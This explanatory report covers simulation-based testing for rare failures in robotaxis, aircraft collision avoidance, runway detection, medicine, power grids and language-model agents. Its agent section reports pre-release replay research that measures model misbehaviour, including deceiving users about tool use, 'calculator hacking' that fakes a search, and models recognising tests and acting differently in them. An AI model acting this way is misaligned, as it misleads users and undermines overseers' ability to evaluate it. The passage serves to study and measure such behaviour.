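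The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's independent study also found an overall crash rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Companies have to report even minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, so the researchers reviewed 736 reports involving automated vehicles and kept only the 22% that they thought a reasonable person would have reported.

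The results varied between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports crash rates 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. The combined figure therefore depends on where the fleet drives and may not predict the result in a new city.

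Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than a careful person in a modern car. It matters less to the claim that replacing average human driving would prevent injuries.

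Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity and understate unusual failures. The recalls support this point. Nobody was hurt in the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes, so they add nothing to Waymo's injury count, but California considered them dangerous enough to close its freeways to the fleet. Assessors should count such failures separately and measure them per closure or school bus encountered instead of per mile.

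### Turning one failure into a family of tests

*世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese column on world models and roadworks, suggests rebuilding a real construction-zone failure as a set of scenes that vary in speed, cone layout, nearby traffic and closure conditions. Engineers would then test the repaired car across the set and check that it had not become too cautious elsewhere.

For the closed freeway lanes, engineers should start by running the old software in a reconstruction of the original event. If the old software passes, the reconstruction lacks whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the repaired software is little evidence that the repair worked. They can then give the planner the exact positions of the cones. If it still enters the closed lane, better recognition won't be enough, and the engineers also need to change how the planner ranks hazards. Poor recognition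 and poor ranking can cause the same mistake, so the family needs tests that isolate each one.

Next, the engineers vary the event. Suppose they choose six features (speed, cone spacing, lighting, signs, nearby traffic and competing hazards), with four values for each. That gives 4,096 combinations, but about 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once. These tests would catch a failure that requires only two conditions, such as darkness and widely spaced cones. They could miss one that requires three, so the engineers should also run a directed search starting from the tests the car only just passed.

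Engineers should keep some kinds of closure out of the repair work so that they can use them to test whether the car has learned more than the original layout. If they develop the repair with cones, they could hold back scenes with barrels, barriers or a moving police roadblock. A Waymo car met such a roadblock on 6 November, when it tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. As Waymo described it, that improvement would not apply to a police roadblock on an otherwise open freeway.

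The family should also include scenes where the right response is to keep going, because a car that stops for every puddle would pass every flood test. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses cited by FOX 7 Austin. Engineers should therefore pair deep water with shallow water, and closed lanes with open lanes beside cones, and report needless stops along with missed hazards.

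Although their causes may be unrelated, the separate recalls could belong to a broader family of failures, because in each one a car first responded to the situation and then went ahead when it should have waited. In the school-bus recall, cars stopped and then moved off too early. The car in San Antonio slowed for the flood but drove into it. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engineers could test for this pattern directly by hiding a bus's stop arm behind a passing lorry, or having an officer step behind a van, and checking whether the car keeps waiting.

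Finally, the repaired software has to handle closures that nobody designed as tests. Suppose the old version entered one closed lane in every 50 closures. To show with 95% confidence that the new version's failure rate is below 2%, it would have to pass about 150 different closures without a mistake. Sending 150 cars past the same closure would provide far less evidence. Waymo could collect some of these encounters in shadow mode, in which a person drives while the software records what it would have done. A plan to enter a closed lane would appear in the record before the car got there.

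The company should decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many encounters it will collect. If the new software makes one mistake in the 150 closures, the upper limit rises to about 3%, and the test no longer shows that the repair is an improvement.

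## Applying the methods to aircraft, medicine, power grids and software agents

Aircraft, medical software, power grids and programs built on language models also fail too rarely, or too dangerously, for engineers to collect many examples. The methods used for driving carry over, but what engineers can simulate well differs by field. They can simulate an aircraft's motion accurately because the physics is well understood, but a pilot's reactions are harder to model. They can test a customer-service program on an exact copy of a company's database, but the simulated customer may be very unrealistic.

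### Simulated encounters between aircraft

Large airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The established system is TCAS. Its successor, ACAS X, comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Both usually issue instructions, called advisories, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Testers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

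Testers can fairly easily compute how an airliner climbs and turns, but describing how two aircraft come to be on a collision course is harder. For this they use an encounter model, a probability distribution over the paths of aircraft that approach each other. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a standard set of encounters drawn from a model based on nine months of American radar data. The model captures how two aircraft's paths depend on each other when air traffic controllers step in.

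Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results for this set and two others.

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Same, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-based model | 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

ACAS X did better than TCAS on all three sets of encounters, so the ranking seems trustworthy. But the collision rates depend heavily on which encounters are used. With TCAS, near mid-air collisions were almost 190 times as common in the last set as in the first. To turn any of these figures into a risk per flight hour, an analyst would also need to know how often such encounters happen.

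### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues then applied adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures described earlier, to prototypes of ACAS X. Their simulator ran the FAA's own software, so only the aircraft, sensors and pilots were simulated. The search varied how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three.

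In several two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds between an advisory and the pilot's response, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft failures, all three received conflicting messages from each other and then the same instruction, so they closed in without separating vertically. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this weakness, which comes from coordinating aircraft in pairs. The search found it too, which is good evidence that the search can find genuine faults, and this one doesn't depend on subtle assumptions about pilots.

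A variant of the search runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. The 28 came from only 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so there were fewer distinct failures than paths. In one of the ACAS X failures, the system's later alerts, which spare pilots unnecessary advisories, left too little time when both aircraft were climbing or descending fast. A car maker could use the same kind of search to find what a software update has made worse.

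The simulated pilots are the least realistic part. They obey every advisory perfectly, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one. Suppose an advisory tells a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, 12 seconds before meeting another aircraft flying level at the same altitude. A pilot who makes the standard response, reacting after five seconds and accelerating upwards at a quarter of g, gains about 136 feet. One who takes eight seconds to react gains about 61 feet, and the encounter becomes a near mid-air collision.

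Lee and colleagues think their model makes some failures look too likely, because it leaves out the earlier traffic alerts that would discourage a pilot from manoeuvring suddenly. Pilots who respond late, or not at all, would bias the estimates in the opposite direction. The simulated sensors also had no noise.

Flight tests can check some of this. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers first fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace, which expose problems in the design and the test methods but don't demonstrate that the system is safe enough. Once the system is fairly mature, line pilots fly with it in normal operations. For ACAS Xa, the version that directly replaces TCAS, this took nine months and covered flights across the United States. Such flights should produce very few near mid-air collisions, if any, but every advisory gives a real pilot response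 time to compare with the assumed five seconds.

### Finding a runway with a camera

ACAS X receives a few numbers about the other aircraft, whereas testing a camera-based landing system requires simulated images. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways in these images, as part of work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. They rendered the view in X-Plane, a flight simulator, and varied the angle of descent from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They counted a test as a failure if the network did not detect the runway.

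In the directed search by Moss and colleagues, described earlier, the network failed 571 of 999 tests, or 57%. After weighting by how often each angle and distance should occur, the estimated failure rate was 0.58%, so 999 random tests would have produced about six failures. The weighting assumed that most approaches come in at close to 3 degrees. Moss and colleagues emphasise that the estimate depends heavily on this assumption, and that recorded flights would give a better estimate.

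The 0.58% is a rate per image, not per landing, and an error in one image is likely to recur in the next, as with a car's cameras. The search varied only the angle and the distance, so it did not measure how often fog, low sun or a different runway would cause a miss. Adding those variables would widen the search, but the result would still depend on how accurately X-Plane draws them.

To check the simulator, Moss and colleagues suggest flying a representative selection of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the network's outputs in flight with those in simulation. If the estimate is right, a random sample of 100 images from normal approaches would have only a 44% chance of including a miss. Testers should therefore fly many of the points where the simulator predicts a miss, along with some where it predicts a clear detection. Steep approaches near the ground are unsafe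 to fly, so they can be tested only in the simulator.

### Why a patient has no exact simulator

No program can compute exactly how a patient will respond to a treatment they have never had. Doctors can't measure the full state of a body, biologists don't know all the rules by which it changes, and nobody can put the patient back into the same state to try a different treatment. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, doctors still don't know what would have happened without it.

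Records of other patients fill this gap only partly, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Suppose a hospital gave a drug to 200 severely ill patients, of whom 60 died, and did not give it to 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 40 died. A simulator trained on these records might predict that the drug raises the risk of death from 5% to 30%, even if the drug actually saved lives. The records contain no severely ill patients who went without the drug, so generating more synthetic patients from them would not reveal its effect. A trial that assigns the drug at random would reveal it, at least for patients like those in the trial.

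Scanners are much easier to simulate than patients. Liu and David describe researchers who used 10,000 synthetic scans from a physics-based simulation to train neural networks to correct medical images, and another 10,000 to train networks that fill in missing data when a scanner takes fewer measurements. The simulator starts from a known image and computes what the scanner would record, so each training example comes with a correct answer that a real patient's scan can't provide.

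Simulated medical images are only as realistic as the simulated body. A rare tumour appears in the data only if the developers include one, and they must choose its shape and density based on the few real cases they have seen. A generator trained on those cases has the same problem. It can produce thousands of images from 40 patients, but most of them may be variations on features those patients shared.

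### Testing synthetic rare cases on real patients

Developers therefore need to test the finished program on real patients whose data was not used to train it or the generator. They should compare it with a version trained without the synthetic cases, and count the results separately for each patient group.

| Real test patients | Flagged without synthetic cases | Flagged with synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
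| 80 with the disease, group A | 40 | 62 |
| 20 with the disease, group B | 10 | 8 |
| 10,000 without the disease | 200 | 300 |

The program now finds 70 of the 100 patients with the disease, up from 50. But it does slightly worse in group B, which could happen if nearly all the cases used to build the generator came from group A. It also raises more false alarms. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, screening 100,000 people would find 20 more patients but raise about 1,000 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed case and a needless follow-up each harm a patient.

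The loss in group B might be due to chance, because 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 19% to 64%. Reliably confirming a fall from 50% to 40% would take a few hundred real patients from that group. If the disease is rare and the group is small, one hospital may not see that many in decades, so developers would have to pool cases from many hospitals or rare-disease registries.

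A program that recommends treatment needs a further check because its advice changes what happens to the patient. Doctors can first run it silently alongside their own decisions, like a car in shadow mode, and look for dangerous advice. Finding out how patients fare when doctors follow the advice takes a randomised trial. Even a trial can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients are treated and none has a serious reaction, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one in 1,000 for the true rate.

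### Known equations and unknown settings in a power grid

The flow of electricity through a grid obeys equations that engineers know very well. In a steady state, the power entering the grid at node i is

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ),

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the voltages at nodes i and j, θᵢⱼ is the difference in the timing of their alternating voltages, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which flows back and forth in every cycle and has a strong effect on voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it.

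These equations hold for whatever equipment is connected at the time, but it is uncertain which equipment will stay connected. Each power plant has protective relays that disconnect it when the voltage gets too high, and a small error in one relay can determine how many plants disconnect. Suppose several solar plants are meant to disconnect at 440 kilovolts (kV), the voltage is 436 kV, and losing any one plant raises it by 3 kV because that plant was absorbing reactive power. If one plant fails, the voltage rises to 439 kV and the others stay connected. But if a second plant's relay reads 2 kV too high, it measures 441 kV and disconnects that plant. The voltage then rises to 442 kV, and all the remaining plants disconnect.

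### The Iberian blackout

A cascade of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power (Power Magazine, *Anatomy of a Blackout*), and restoring the last supplies took around 17 hours (UKERC, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026). An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators (summarised in ENTSO-E, 2026). UKERC adds that neither too much renewable energy nor a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, caused the collapse.

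*The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) describes the final stage. Many plants were operating at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power followed their output instead of responding to the voltage. As the voltage rose, relays began disconnecting generation. Each disconnection reduced the amount of reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage at other plants. The system collapsed about 30 seconds after the first disconnection.

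Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had run its usual calculations for the day, which it says always assume that all generators meet their legal obligations (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Some did not. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, lists conventional generators that delivered less than 75% of the required voltage response, and wind and solar plants with badly designed overvoltage protection. A calculation can solve the network equations perfectly and still be wrong if it assumes a response that the generators don't deliver.

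Where voltage is measured also matters. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) explains that many renewable plants connect through shared substations. Fast changes on the 400 kV side caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side, where protection disconnected the plants. A simulation that represented only the 400 kV grid would have missed these disconnections. *The Race between Protection and Control* also notes that existing methods leave out the plants' relay settings and don't compare how fast the controls and relays act.

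Human decisions are another gap. Spanish operators switch shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning, and suggests that so many can make it harder for operators to keep track of the state of the grid. A simulator could include a realistic delay for each action, so a reactor that takes a minute to switch on would not help stop a 30-second cascade, but it is much harder to simulate which action a worried operator will choose.

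Red Eléctrica and EPRI's sponsors, the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, all have a stake in who is blamed. But Red Eléctrica's admission about its assumptions is consistent with EPRI's more general remark that such planning depends on accurate models and timely reassessment.

A later simulation in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) includes the missing details by adding protection settings, transformer adjustments and voltages inside the plants to a test system with 2,000 nodes. It reproduces the mechanism of the blackout and detects the event that starts it. This is good evidence that those details are enough to produce such a cascade, but weaker evidence that engineers could have predicted this one, because the modelers already knew what had happened.

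Engineers can't stage a national blackout to check a simulated one, but they can check individual steps of the simulation. They can feed a test voltage into a relay and see when it acts, or compare a plant's recorded response to an ordinary voltage change with the model's. They can also replay near misses from Spain, where EPRI reports that overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generators and customers before the blackout there. However, Digital Substation reports that the grid had too few high-speed measuring devices for investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout.

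### Simulated customers for software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by searching a database or editing files. Developers can copy a database exactly and reset it after every test, so this part of the simulation can be perfect. Users are much harder to simulate, and in most tests a second language model plays that role.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated users with real people. The study tested the same agent with every user on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with the 451 human participants. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. A developer who relied on that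 simulator would estimate the failure rate at 22% instead of 36%.

The simulated customers made the job too easy. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained about mistakes. Only 1% of messages from the GPT-4o customer were short, compared with 29% of those from people. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a more human-like persona for another model and tried it on 50 tasks, some of its behavior became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

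The benchmark's definition of success was also a problem, and making the simulated customer more realistic would not fix it. The benchmark counts a conversation as successful if the database ends in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the shopping tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with American participants was 45.2%, but this small difference hides larger errors in opposite directions that largely cancel. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation,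 and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

Some of the first error is probably due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Chance can't easily explain the poor result on the 60% tasks.

The simulation also represented some people better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks attempted by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those attempted by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated users would therefore have missed that the agent served the second group worse.

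In both studies, the participants were playing a role. A person whose own money is at stake may be less patient still.

### Replaying past conversations

Developers can start from real conversations instead of inventing users, which is close to log replay. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes past conversations with users' identities removed, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same checks on real traffic show whether the earlier results correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

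Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, a method can get their order right and achieve a high correlation while still being wrong about each rate by a factor of three.

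A tougher test is to compare replay with the guess that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay beat this guess in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It beat the guess in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers mostly want to know about changes this large, so replay seems useful, but it can't yet distinguish a slightly safer model from a slightly worse one.

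The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. The large errors remained, so most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

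Language models, unlike cars, can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. Replaying real conversations makes the test harder to recognise. A detector model classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

People outside OpenAI can also use the method, but less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

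### Mock tools and rare failures

An agent that edits files or sends messages can't safely replay its work on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the response each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

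This shows only that the responses look right to the judge, and they could still be wrong. A mock tool might report that a program passed its tests when the real program would have crashed, and the report could look ordinary. Where possible, developers should run the command on the copied code, as this simulator could, and compare a sample of the invented responses with real ones.

Replay is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that selects riskier conversations more often. This would still miss failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked, because nobody has yet had the conversations that would reveal them.

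The table matches the weakest simulated part in each field with the real evidence that would do most to correct it.

| Field | Weakest simulated component | Most useful real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | How quickly and correctly pilots respond | Response times of line pilots in normal operations |
| Runway detection | Camera images in varied weather and light | Flight-test images, including predicted misses and predicted detections |
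| Medicine | Response to an untried treatment; appearance of rare disease | Randomised trials; real patients from other hospitals, counted by group |
| Power grids | Relay settings, generators' voltage response and operators' decisions | Relay tests and recordings of earlier voltage disturbances |
| Software agents | Users' behaviour and the responses of live tools | Recent real conversations, with the same measurements repeated after release |
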